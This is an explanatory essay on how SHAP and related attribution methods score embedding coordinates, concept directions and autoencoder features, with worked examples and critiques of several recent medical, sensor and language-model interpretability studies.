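Activation functions are one reason a network can learn to use its own axes differently from others. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If the developer first rotates $(1,-1)$ to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ again. The ReLU's effect therefore depends on the choice of axes. This reason applies most directly when the embedding consists of ReLU outputs. In many transformers, no such function acts on the embedding itself.

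The optimiser can also favour particular axes. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, but Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each parameter's step by the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If the gradient for two parameters is $(3,1)$, Adam's first step has the same size for both, so its direction is $(1,1)$. With axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is about $(1.4, 2.8)$ and the step is again $(1,1)$, which points along $(1,0)$ in the original axes, so the same data and loss lead to a different update. SensorFM, the encoder for wearable sensors, was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

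The head can depend on the axes too. Boosted trees compare one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so trees trained on a rotated embedding will usually make different predictions. A penalty on a linear head's squared weights does not depend on the axes, because rotation does not change the length of the weight vector. If training minimises the penalised loss exactly, a linear head trained on the rotated embedding makes the same predictions as the original, but the coordinate scores still differ.

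These arguments show that axes can be special, but not how special they are in a particular encoder. A developer can get some idea by comparing each coordinate's distribution over many images with the distributions along random directions. If a few coordinates have extreme values and random directions don't, the axes are special to some degree.

Even then, a special axis need not stand for one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews attempts to explain networks by their individual neurons. Early researchers hoped that neurons would be natural units, partly by analogy with neuroscience, but they found single neurons that responded to several kinds of features. Later researchers found the same in attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide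 into their architectural parts.

Suppose coordinate 17 rises by 2 if a picture contains pointed ears and by another 2 if it contains snow, and its weight for "fox" is 0.5. Either feature alone adds 1 to the coordinate's score, so the score can't show which one was in the picture. Suppose also that coordinate 40 rises by 2 for snow only and has a weight of $-0.5$. In a snowy picture without ears, coordinate 17 scores 1 and coordinate 40 scores $-1$, relative to a picture with neither. Snow doesn't change the head's output for "fox", because the two effects always cancel, but a ranking of coordinates would show two strong responses to it.

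### Ranking coordinates without naming them

Several recent studies rank coordinates anyway. Saad, Abdelrazek and Abdelmaksoud (2026), in *An algorithmic system for arabic fake news detection using neural networks*, trained a neural network head to classify news articles as real or fake from the embeddings of CAMeLBERT, an Arabic text encoder whose weights they kept fixed. The head's accuracy was 95.5%. They explained it with the SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which implements a version of Deep SHAP, using 100 training embeddings as the background set. They scored all 768 coordinates for 500 test articles, and coordinates 566 and 729 were among the most influential.

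Saad and colleagues say that these coordinates do not correspond to linguistic features that a person could interpret. They still conclude that the classifier must use the full richness of the embedding, because the scores are spread over many coordinates. This doesn't follow, because a linear head with one output uses a single direction in the embedding, but its scores are spread over all 768 coordinates unless that direction lines up with a few axes. A head whose first hidden layer has $k$ units uses at most $k$ directions. The rank of that layer's weight matrix would be better evidence of how much of the embedding the head can use.

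They also ran LIME on the words of individual articles. For each altered version of a text, they computed a new CAMeLBERT embedding and passed it to the head, so these explanations cover the encoder as well. Informal Egyptian expressions, such as the equivalents of "they are saying" and "hey people", counted towards "fake". Names of institutions, "December" and "2025" counted towards "real".

A date is a poor reason to believe an article, so a reader who sees the word scores can suspect that the association may come from how the researchers collected the real and fake articles. Saad and colleagues describe such patterns as tendencies of the dataset. A reader could not have formed this suspicion from the ranks of coordinates 566 and 729, and the study does not connect either coordinate to a word.

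A ranking can be harder to interpret when it mixes embedding coordinates with named inputs. In *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for diagnosis of drug-resistant tuberculosis*, Mnyambo, Aly and colleagues (2026) combined chest X-rays with patient records to separate drug-resistant tuberculosis from cases that respond to standard drugs. The data covered 6,279 patients from 11 countries. An image transformer turned each X-ray into 768 coordinates, and a penalised regression kept 378 of them, along with 35 patient variables. Boosted trees then made the prediction, and the researchers explained the trees with Tree SHAP.

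Coordinate 730 had the highest mean absolute score, 0.0202. The number of people a patient meets each day was second at 0.0158, followed by employment status and coordinate 136, both at 0.0114. Sixteen of the top twenty inputs were coordinates. Mnyambo and colleagues state that a single coordinate has no explicit clinical or radiological meaning and that its score measures only its contribution in the embedding space. They still describe the X-ray embedding as the main driver of the predictions.

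The accuracy figures make this description hard to interpret. The study measures ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen resistant case above a randomly chosen sensitive one.

| Inputs to the boosted trees | ROC-AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray coordinates | 0.722 | 0.692–0.752 |
| Patient variables | 0.886 | 0.869–0.903 |
| Both | 0.872 | 0.852–0.892 |

Adding the X-ray coordinates did not improve the model, and the small drop could be due to chance. The coordinates can still have high scores, because the scores describe what the combined model uses. Trees with 378 extra inputs will use some of them, even if the other inputs would have been enough.

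A sum of mean absolute scores can overstate the effect of the embedding as a whole, because taking absolute values removes any cancellation between coordinates. If two coordinates score 1 and $-1$ for every patient, each has a mean absolute score of 1, but their combined effect is always zero. Correlated coordinates can often behave like this. Adding up the scores in the top twenty would make the image look even more important, with a total of 0.139 for its sixteen coordinates and 0.041 for the four patient variables.

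Two clinicians reviewed ten cases and found the explanations plausible. They looked at patient-level data such as lung cavities, anaemia and exposure to other patients. Their review supports explanations that use these data, but it cannot support the score of coordinate 730, because clinicians have no expectation about that coordinate to compare the score with.

### Naming a coordinate by what it correlates with

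A user can try to name the top coordinates after scoring them. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech*, did this with 1,189 recordings, each up to 30 seconds long, of people describing a picture. The recordings came from 703 healthy people, 81 with mild cognitive impairment and 405 with Alzheimer's disease. The best of the 18 encoders they compared was Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model that gives an embedding of 1,024 coordinates. The head had one hidden layer of 80 units and also received each person's age and sex. It classified 73% of the recordings correctly.

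Li and colleagues used SHAP to find the five most important input coordinates for each class. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each of these coordinates from measurements of the speech, drawn from two standard lists of 89 acoustic features and 108 word-use features.

The top coordinates for healthy speakers rose with the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which is high when a voice is clear and regular. For Alzheimer's disease, they rose with jitter and shimmer, the small variations in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. Both results fit what clinicians know about voices and cognitive decline. Age was also among the top inputs for Alzheimer's disease, but it is a separate input, so no regression is needed to identify what it represents. Li and colleagues call the embeddings "partially interpretable".

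How partial this is depends on how well the measurements predict each coordinate. The article's main text reports which associations are significant but not how much variance they explain. With this many recordings, even a weak association can be significant. If the regressions used all 1,189, a simple correlation of 0.06 would be significant at the 5% level, although the measurement would account for less than 0.4% of the coordinate's variance. Li and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, which makes the threshold stricter. But even at the 0.1% level, a correlation of about 0.1 would be significant, with the measurement accounting for about 1% of the variance.

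The share of variance explained can also be misleading. A regression with 197 predictors and 1,189 recordings explains about $197/1188$, or 17%, of the variance in the data it was fitted to, even if every predictor is noise. A developer should therefore measure the share on recordings that were not used to fit the regression.

With a linear head, the regression also divides the score. Let $\hat z_i$ be the value that the speech measurements predict for coordinate $i$. Then

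$$w_i(z_i - \bar z_i) = w_i(\hat z_i - \bar z_i) + w_i(z_i - \hat z_i).$$

The measurements describe only the part of the score that contains $\hat z_i$. If they explain 30% of the coordinate's variance, they also explain 30% of the variance in its score, so calling the coordinate "shimmer" because of a correlation leaves out the other 70%.

Even a good prediction can give the wrong idea of why the head uses a coordinate. Suppose that pitch accounts for 90% of a coordinate's variance and an unmeasured sign of disease for the other 10%, and that patients and healthy speakers have the same range of pitch. Only the sign of disease then helps to separate the two groups. From the regression, we would still label the coordinate "pitch", which describes most of the variation in the score but not what makes the coordinate useful for diagnosis.

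The axes cause a separate problem, which the regression could avoid by predicting the quantities that the head computes from the coordinates, rather than single coordinates. For a linear head, this quantity is the logit. For the head in the speech study, the quantities would be the weighted sums that enter the 80 hidden units. None of these depend on the axes of the embedding, and they include whatever the other 1,019 coordinates contribute.

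### Scores that pass through principal components

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* describes a head attribution that involves a change of axes. SensorFM's developers summarised each person's embeddings by their means and standard deviations over all days. They reduced these summaries to 50 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and trained linear heads on the components for 35 health tasks. To explain the heads, they returned to the original coordinates.

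If $V$ is the matrix whose 50 rows are the components and $\beta$ holds the head's weights on them, the equivalent weights on the original coordinates are

$$w = V^\top\beta.$$

The formula for linear heads then gives the exact scores.

The change of axes still affects the scores. Suppose, reversing the rotation example, that two coordinates are always equal. Their only principal component lies along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. For a person at $(1,1)$, the component has the value $\sqrt2$, and with a weight of $\sqrt2$ it scores 2. Mapping the weight back gives $(1,1)$, so the original coordinates score 1 each. Both sets of scores are exact, but they are for different players.

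Scores for the principal components have the advantage that they would stay the same if a developer rotated the embedding, unlike scores for the original coordinates, because the components would rotate with it (provided that no two have equal variance). But the components depend on which people are in the data and on the scale of each coordinate, so they may differ between samples. The original axes are the same in every sample, which makes them convenient for comparing tasks, as SensorFM's developers wanted to do.

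They averaged the absolute score of each coordinate over all the people in a task to get a profile for that task, then measured how similar the profiles were. Two standard estimates of heart disease risk had similar profiles, as did weight and body-mass index. Less expectedly, so did impaired sleep and perceived stress, and a measure of insulin resistance and a depression score. They interpret similarity as the degree to which two tasks use the same dimensions of the embedding. The paper's results refer to cosine similarity, but its methods section defines a measure based on the sum of absolute differences, scaled so that the least similar pair of tasks gets zero.

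Under either definition, the similarity depends on the axes. Suppose two coordinates vary independently with equal variance, and one task has the weights $(1,1)$ and another $(1,-1)$. The two tasks' predictions are uncorrelated, but taking absolute values removes the minus sign, so the profiles are identical and the similarity is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the weights are $(0,\sqrt2)$ and $(\sqrt2,0)$, and the profiles no longer overlap, although both heads make the same predictions as before.

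Correlating two heads' predictions for the same people is therefore a safer way to compare tasks. For the two heart disease estimates, this correlation would probably agree with the profiles, since the labels are closely related. The link between insulin resistance and depression needs this check before anyone looks for a biological explanation.

Reducing the embedding first leaves fewer players. When the researchers had language-model agents search for better heads, almost all the best solutions reduced the embedding to between 50 and 100 dimensions, and linear models were more common than nonlinear ones. Fifty scores are easier to inspect than several hundred, but the components, like the original coordinates, have no names.

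### Whole modalities as players

If single coordinates have no meaning, a user can choose more meaningful players. When a head receives an embedding and other inputs, the simplest choice is to treat the whole embedding as one player. If the two players are an X-ray embedding and a set of patient variables, each player's score is again the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second.

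Suppose the log odds of resistance rise by 0.5 with the image alone, by 1.5 with the patient variables alone and by 1.6 with both. The image's score is $\frac12(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3$, and the patient variables' score is $\frac12(1.5 + 1.1) = 1.3$. The image's score is below 0.5 because the image adds only 0.1 when the patient variables are already present.

These scores don't depend on the choice of axes for the embedding, and positive and negative effects within the embedding cancel before any absolute value is taken. They also take little compute. Mnyambo and colleagues sort their patient variables into behavioural, clinical, demographic and radiological groups. Adding the X-ray embedding as a fifth player gives 32 coalitions, few enough to evaluate all of them instead of sampling.

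A single score for the embedding doesn't show what in the X-ray produced that score. In the tuberculosis data, the radiological variables are radiologists' descriptions of chest X-rays, so they may repeat information in the embedding. If the two are separate players, the embedding's score measures its contribution alongside those descriptions. A user who wants to know what imaging contributes as a whole would need to put both in the same group.

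### Heads that use few coordinates

Another approach is to train a head that uses only a few coordinates, so that a person can examine each one. In 2021, Wong, Santurkar and Madry fitted sparse linear heads to the features of deep networks. They reported that the networks stayed accurate and that people could use the small sets of features to find spurious correlations and explain errors.

A sparse head solves the problem of having 768 small scores. The coordinates it leaves out are null players, and the formula for linear heads gives exact scores for the rest. However, a sparse head does not remove the dependence on axes. The usual penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for the weights $(1,1)$ but 1.41 for their rotated version, $(0,\sqrt2)$. The penalty on the same classifier therefore depends on the axes, so the encoder's axes influence which classifier the penalty favours.

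How sparse the head becomes depends on the penalty. The tuberculosis study selected inputs with a regression that penalized both absolute and squared weights, and its setting of 0.1 put most of the emphasis on the squared weights. The regression kept 378 embedding coordinates (49%). This is useful for removing redundant inputs, but it leaves too many coordinates to inspect one by one.

A coordinate that responds to both ears and snow still responds to both when the head is sparse. The sparse head may even be less able to separate them, because the penalty may have removed the coordinate that cancelled the effect of snow. A sparse head is also a new model, so if a hospital already uses a dense head, the sparse head's scores explain the dense head's predictions only to the extent that both heads compute their predictions in the same way.

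### Concept directions

The players can also be directions in the embedding that the user has chosen for their meaning. To find a direction for snow, a developer collects pictures with and without snow and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell their embeddings apart. The probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction $d$. The embedding's difference from the baseline then splits into a part along $d$ and a remainder $r$:

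$$z - \bar z = c\,d + r, \qquad c = d\cdot(z - \bar z).$$

For a linear head, the concept's score is $c\,(w\cdot d)$ and the remainder's score is $w\cdot r$. A rotation turns $z$, $w$ and $d$ together, so neither score changes.

The scores do depend on which other concepts are players. Return to the head with weights $(1,1)$, the embedding $(1,1)$ and a baseline of zeros, and let the direction for snow be $(1,0)$. With snow as the only concept, it scores 1 and the remainder scores 1. Now add pointed ears, with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two directions together account for the whole embedding, since

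$$(1,1) = 0.25\,(1,0) + 1.25\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

Snow now scores 0.25 and ears score 1.75. The picture and the head are the same as before, but the two directions overlap, so part of what first counted as snow now counts as ears. If the directions were at right angles, adding one would not change the other's score.

Flaws in the examples also affect the direction. If most of the snowy pictures show foxes and most of the others do not, the probe may find a direction that mixes snow with foxes, and the "snow" score will be high for any fox. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems that probes need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts and that they detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe can find snow in the embedding even if the head does not use it. For a linear head, the product $w\cdot d$ does address this second problem, because it is zero if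 moving along $d$ leaves the logit unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Concept directions require the user to know in advance which concepts to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the embeddings themselves. It approximates each embedding as

$$z \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_k$ are learned directions and the activations $a_k \ge 0$ show how strongly each one is present. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. There can be many more directions than coordinates, so a feature for ears and a feature for snow need not share one.

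With the features as players, a linear head again has a formula. If $\varepsilon$ is the part of the embedding that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and bars denote averages over the background set, then

$$w\cdot(z - \bar z) = \sum_k (w\cdot d_k)(a_k - \bar a_k) + w\cdot(\varepsilon - \bar\varepsilon).$$

Each term in the sum except the last is one feature's score. The last term is the score for the autoencoder's error, which must also be a player for the scores to add up to the change in the logit. If the logit rises by 2 and the features account for 1.2 of it, the other 0.8 comes from something the autoencoder did not capture, and a report that lists only the features would leave out 40% of the change.

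For a nonlinear head, Kernel SHAP can switch features on and off by adding or removing their directions. Most features are inactive for any one input. If the baseline has no active features, every feature that is inactive for the input is a null player and can be left out. With 50 of 32,768 features active and one further player for the error, 51 players remain. The SHAP library's default budget would then be 2,150 coalitions, or about 42 per player.

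Rotating the embedding does not change these scores if the learned directions rotate with it. The scores are still ambiguous, though, because a set with more directions than coordinates can often describe the same embedding in several ways. Take the embedding $(1,1)$ and the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The embedding could be the sum of the first two directions, each with an activation of 1, or the third alone, with an activation of $\sqrt2$. With weights of $(1,1)$, the scores are $(1,1,0)$ in the first case and $(0,0,2)$ in the second.

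The penalty on activations is lower for the single direction, since 1.41 is less than 2. But an autoencoder that had not learned the diagonal direction would have to use the other two. The number of features and the strength of the penalty can therefore determine whether an explanation contains one large score or two smaller ones, as the axes did in the original example. A developer can train several autoencoders with different settings and report only the features that keep their scores across them.

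In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues say that current methods for dividing networks into parts, including this one, lack solid theoretical foundations. They also treat the description of a part as a hypothesis to test. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If the top pictures for a feature all contain snow, "snow" is a reasonable guess, but "white background" would fit the same pictures. Testing the feature on a picture of a fox against a white wall would help to decide between them.

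## What a head attribution leaves out about the encoder

Coordinates, concept directions and autoencoder features all describe the embedding after the encoder has produced it. Even if a player has a reliable name, such as "snow", its score depends only on how the head used its value, not on how the encoder computed that value. A better estimator or a better name doesn't change this.

### Two encoders with the same explanation

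The argument rests on three premises.

1. Kernel SHAP's scores depend only on the value function $v$ and on which coalitions the software happens to draw. If two models have the same $v(S)$ for every coalition, the same draws give them the same scores.
2. For a head attribution, the head, the embedding $z$ and the $B$ background embeddings determine $v$.
3. The encoder produces these embeddings and has no other part in the calculation.

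Two encoders that produce the same $B + 1$ vectors therefore get the same head attribution, even if they produce different vectors for every other image.

Suppose that a network looks for signs of a disease in scans. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the scan shows a lesion and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the scan carries the printed marker of a particular hospital. One encoder responds to the lesion, $g(x) = (x_1, x_1)$, and another responds to the marker, $g(x) = (x_2, x_2)$. Training could produce the second encoder if that hospital treats most of the sick patients. With the head $h(z) = 2z_1 + z_2$, the logits are:

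| Scan | Lesion encoder | Marker encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and marker | 3 | 3 |
| Lesion only | 3 | 0 |
| Marker only | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The scan being explained contains both the lesion and the marker, and the baseline scan contains neither. Both encoders turn these scans into $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so the head attribution is $(2, 1)$ in both networks. An attribution to the contents of the scan would distinguish the networks, because it would give the lesion 3 and the marker 0 in one, and the reverse in the other.

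Here the coordinate scores are identical even though the predictions differ on half the possible scans. This is the reverse of the rotation example, where two networks made the same predictions for every image but had different scores.

With a linear head, two encoders with similar embeddings also get similar scores. If their values for coordinate $i$ differ by at most $\delta$ on every image involved, the scores for that coordinate differ by at most $2|w_i|\delta$. Switching to integrated gradients or an exact Shapley algorithm doesn't help tell the encoders apart, because these methods also use only the head and the embeddings.

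The scores do not show the gap, because they add up to the full change in the head's output, which is also the network's output. In both networks, $2 + 1$ equals the rise in the logit from 0 to 3. But the head attribution does not explain why the embedding changed from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and in a real network nearly all the computation goes into producing that change.

An attribution to image regions depends on much more of the encoder's behaviour than a head attribution does, because each coalition is a new masked image the encoder must process. But it uses the encoder's outputs only on masked versions of one image, so two encoders that differ only on other images could get the same scores.

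### Comparing many images

One objection is that developers rarely examine only one image. Head attributions for thousands of scans do provide information about the encoder. One scan with the marker but no lesion is enough to distinguish the two encoders above, because its scores are $(0, 0)$ with the lesion encoder and $(2, 1)$ with the marker encoder.

This works only if the data include such a scan. If every patient with a lesion came from the hospital with the marker, and every other patient came from elsewhere, the two networks would agree on every scan in the dataset, and no number of explanations could tell them apart. A developer would have to create the missing scan, for example by painting over the marker.

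Once that scan exists, the attribution adds little. Painting over the marker lowers the logit from 3 to 0 in one network and leaves it at 3 in the other, so the logit alone is enough to tell the two networks apart. With a linear head and a fixed background set, the scores vary across images exactly as the coordinates do. The developer learns about the encoder by choosing images that differ in a known way.

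### Questions about the head alone

The encoder doesn't matter for some questions. Suppose a hospital uses one frozen encoder for several diagnostic heads, and its engineers want to delete 100 embedding coordinates to save storage. They need to know how each head responds to those coordinates, and a head attribution addresses this directly. It also addresses whether a head relies more on the embedding or on the patient's age, and why two heads disagree about the same scan. Both heads receive the same embedding, so a difference between their outputs must come from the heads.

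A head attribution can support the claim that the head relies on coordinate 17. Concluding that the system relies on the lesion also requires evidence that coordinate 17 responds to lesions.

That evidence is easier to obtain if the head's inputs are measurements with known definitions. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple-Instance Learning of Glomerular Pathomics and Subtype Ratios for eGFR Classification*, used such measurements to predict kidney function from biopsy images of 162 patients. Software outlined the glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, and measured 308 properties of each, such as size, shape and staining. A neural network encoded each glomerulus separately and summed the encodings, weighted by attention. It combined this sum with the proportions of five glomerulus types, such as healthy or scarred, to predict whether the patient's filtration rate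 was above or below a standard threshold.

The network sampled 256 glomeruli per patient, so scoring all 308 measurements of each glomerulus separately would have required 78,848 players. Shi and colleagues instead averaged each original measurement over the glomeruli, weighted by the network's attention, and applied Kernel SHAP to the 308 averages and the five shares. For each coalition, they passed the averaged measurements through the trained network as if the patient had a single glomerulus.

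This leaves out two parts of the model. The attention weights stay fixed, so if an unusual texture makes the network attend to a glomerulus, that effect is missing from the texture's score. The order of the calculation also changes. If $e$ is the encoder for one glomerulus and $a_i$ are the attention weights, the network uses the first of these expressions for its prediction and the explanation uses the second:

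$$\sum_i a_i\, e(x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad e\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big).$$

Applying $e$ before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterward for every patient only if $e$ is linear, apart from a constant. Suppose $e$ is a ReLU and two glomeruli with equal weights have values of 2 and $-2$ for one measurement. The network applies the ReLU first and then averages 2 and 0, which gives 1. The explanation applies the ReLU to the average of 2 and $-2$, which gives 0. The scores therefore may not add up to the change in the network's actual prediction.

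Shi and colleagues state that the scores explain the averaged vector and are not an exact decomposition of the full model. The measurements with the highest scores described how staining varies from the centre of a glomerulus to its edge. The shares of healthy and fully scarred glomeruli also ranked high.

Named inputs make these results easier to discuss than a high score for coordinate 730, but an input's name doesn't show what produced its value. The researchers did not normalise the staining, and nobody checked the software's outlines by hand on 145 of the 162 slides. A high score for staining near the edge could reflect diseased tissue, a difference in how the laboratory prepared the slide, or an outline that was slightly too wide. Telling these apart would require checking the slides and outlines.

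### Explaining a second model that reads the first

Sometimes the classifier that SHAP explains is not part of the network of interest at all. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. They used its attention heads, which are unrelated to a classifier head. When an attention head processes a word, it spreads weights $p_j$ that sum to 1 over the words so far. The researchers measured the spread as

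$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

which is 0 if all the weight is on one word and 0.9 if it is divided equally among ten. They averaged this number over the words in a passage, so each attention head contributed one input. The models had between 448 and 4,096 attention heads. A logistic regression then learned to predict from these inputs whether the answer was correct, and SHAP explained the logistic regression.

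A high score means that the logistic regression used the spread of that attention head, not that the attention head helped produce the answer. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight widely whenever a question is long, long questions are harder, and nothing later in the model uses that attention head's output. Its spread could predict errors well even though the attention head causes none. To find out whether the attention head affects the answers, a researcher would have to change its output and run the language model again.

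Ostmeier and colleagues report that the middle layers carry the most signal. As evidence, they averaged the depths of the layers with above-average SHAP values, on a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, and got results between 0.33 and 0.57. These averages can't establish the claim by themselves, because important layers at depths of 0.1 and 0.9 would also average 0.5.

The scores of individual attention heads may also be specific to a dataset. On the dataset it was trained on, the logistic regression had a ROC-AUC 0.14 higher than a plain average of the spread over all attention heads, but on a different dataset it did no better than that average. The SHAP values describe the differences between attention heads that the regression learned, and those differences were useful mainly on the training dataset.

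### Masking the image instead

The most direct way to include the encoder is to make image regions the players and run the whole network for every coalition, which takes far more computation than evaluating only the head. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with 1,000 evaluations per explanation. They had trained only the last block of layers and the head on chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset. The earlier layers kept their weights from training on ordinary photographs.

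In an X-ray of a patient with a pacemaker, the region containing the pacemaker raised the predicted probability of an enlarged heart. The network also used the heart itself. Pacemakers are more common in patients with heart disease but don't enlarge the heart, so the pacemaker is a real counterpart to the hospital's marker. A head attribution for the same network would have scored the 1,024 coordinates of its embedding, none of which is labelled "pacemaker".

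Sourget and colleagues had other evidence that the network used unexpected parts of the images. For all five conditions they studied, networks trained on full X-rays performed better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. They also showed a radiology resident X-rays with the lungs removed. The resident found two of the 35 cases of the conditions in these images. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

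They also examined embeddings of eye photographs from another set of networks, which classified the photographs as healthy or showing glaucoma. Removing the optic disc, the area doctors examine to diagnose the disease, hardly changed the embeddings, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to those of the full images. Keeping only the disc lowered the similarity to 0.69. But the disc was more useful for classification than the rest of the image. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for networks trained and tested without it.

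Sourget and colleagues suggest that the embeddings are similar because the images share most of their pixels. Cosine similarity also treats all directions alike, while a linear head responds only to changes along its weight vectors. Two embeddings of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 are 14 degrees apart and differ by about a quarter of that length. This may be enough to reverse a prediction if the difference lies along a weight vector.

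A region's SHAP score does not show which property of the region the network used. In a photograph of an eye with glaucoma, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope. Doctors look for signs of glaucoma by comparing the size of the disc with that of the cup, a hollow at its centre, but a network may use a different property. For networks trained on the disc alone, enlarging the visible area around the disc in only one of the two classes was enough to raise the ROC-AUC to 1.0. These networks responded to the size of the visible area, which is not a sign of glaucoma. Faint noise from a particular scanner would also be hard to detect with region scores, because it covers the whole image and no single region would stand out.

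### Attributing the coordinates to the inputs

A developer can keep the embedding in the explanation by attributing each of its coordinates to the inputs. Feito-Casares, Melgarejo-Meseguer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* for a network that detects attacks on household devices such as cameras. The network receives 98 measurements of each flow of traffic between two devices, along with information about the devices, and places the flow at a point on a two-dimensional map. The researchers estimated Shapley values separately for the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates.

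For attacks that flood a device with traffic, using the port for domain-name requests moved a flow to the right on the map (a score of 0.32), and the number of packets moved it to the left ($-0.28$). The map also helped to explain why the network's F1 score for these attacks fell from 0.97 to 0.66. Over time, traffic from the Mirai botnet had moved into the area of the flooding attacks. Where the two kinds of attack overlapped, the most important measurements included the variance of packet sizes and a port category for a messaging protocol. Feito-Casares and colleagues conclude that the botnet's traffic had come to resemble ordinary flooding.

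Like *CLAIRE*'s scores for factory sensors, these scores leave out how the coordinates affect the predicted class. They are practical partly because there are only two coordinates. An embedding of 768 coordinates and an image of 196 patches would produce 150,528 scores, too many for anyone to read. Computing them would take no more work than explaining the whole network once, because each pass through the encoder returns all 768 coordinates.

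### Chaining the two steps

The two explanations can be combined. The head attribution gives each coordinate a score, and the encoder attribution divides that coordinate's change among the inputs. For a single baseline, let $\phi_k(h)$ be the score of coordinate $k$ at the head, and let $\phi_j(g_k)$ be the part of its change that input $j$ accounts for. The chained score of input $j$ is

$$\psi_j = \sum_k \frac{\phi_j(g_k)}{z_k - z'_k}\,\phi_k(h).$$

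The fraction is input $j$'s share of the change in coordinate $k$. Chen and colleagues, who use this rule to explain series of models, set the term to zero if the coordinate doesn't change. For each coordinate that does change, the shares add up to 1, so the chained scores add up to the full change in the output. For a background set, the software repeats the calculation for each baseline and averages the results.

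Chaining the head's attributions with the encoder's can give scores that differ from the Shapley values of the whole network, even if both steps are exact. Take an encoder with the coordinates $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_1x_2$, and the head $h(z) = z_1z_2$. At $x = (1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, the head's output rises from 0 to 1. The rise requires both coordinates, so each scores 0.5. All of $z_1$'s score goes to $x_1$, while $z_2$'s is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The chained scores are therefore 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, whereas the Shapley values of the whole network are 0.5 each.

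| Input | Through $z_1$ | Through $z_2$ | Chained score | Direct Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The direct values are equal because the network's output is 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The chained calculation counts $x_1$ once as $z_1$ and again as part of $z_2$. It also lets the two coordinates vary independently, so it evaluates the head at $(0,1)$. No combination of inputs produces that embedding, because $z_2$ cannot be 1 when $x_1$ is 0.

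With a linear head, chaining can be exact. By additivity, the Shapley value of input $j$ for the whole network is

$$\phi_j(f) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_j(g_k).$$

This agrees with the chained formula unless a coordinate has the same value for the input and the baseline. For example, suppose the encoder has one coordinate, $z = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, and the head returns it unchanged. The output is 0 at both the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, so the rule for unchanged coordinates gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of zero. But changing $x_1$ alone would raise the output to 1, and also changing $x_2$ would bring it back to 0. The direct values are 0.5 and $-0.5$, and multiplying by the head's weight instead of the ratio recovers them. This difference may often matter for an embedding of ReLU outputs, since many coordinates can be inactive for both the image and the baseline.

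Exact chaining saves no computation, because computing the encoder's Shapley values already requires running masked images through the encoder. Deep SHAP avoids these runs by using formulas for small components of the network. Lundberg and Lee list linear functions, max pooling and activation functions with one input as components with simple solutions for their Shapley values. Their list does not include the attention layers of a transformer, which multiply their inputs together.

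Deep SHAP is fast, but its attributions have a systematic error. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review, explains that DeepLIFT, whose rules Deep SHAP uses, is biased because of the chain rule and the approximations within each layer. Running the software longer reduces Kernel SHAP's sampling error but does not change this bias.

The size of the bias depends on the rule used for each component. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies every input to a unit by the same ratio, as the chained formula does, and gives zero to both inputs in the ReLU example. Its RevealCancel rule treats the positive inputs as one player and the negative inputs as another, computes the two players' exact Shapley values, and splits each value among the inputs in that group. Each group in the ReLU example has one member, so the rule returns the correct 0.5 and $-0.5$. According to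 *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), RevealCancel requires more computation and ideally comes closer to the Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that their method is still useful. They tested it by hiding features in the order of their scores and measuring the effect on the output. They report that it performed as well as methods like Kernel SHAP in about a tenth of the running time. This test shows that the order of the features was sensible, but it gives less assurance about the size of each score, which can be wrong without changing the order.

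They also describe a setting where Kernel SHAP can't be used on the whole system. A bank may base its decision on a credit score from another company's model, and neither company will share its model. An explanation of the bank's model alone would stop at the credit score, just as a head attribution stops at the embedding. With chaining, the other company can divide the credit score's attribution among the customer's original data and keep its model private.

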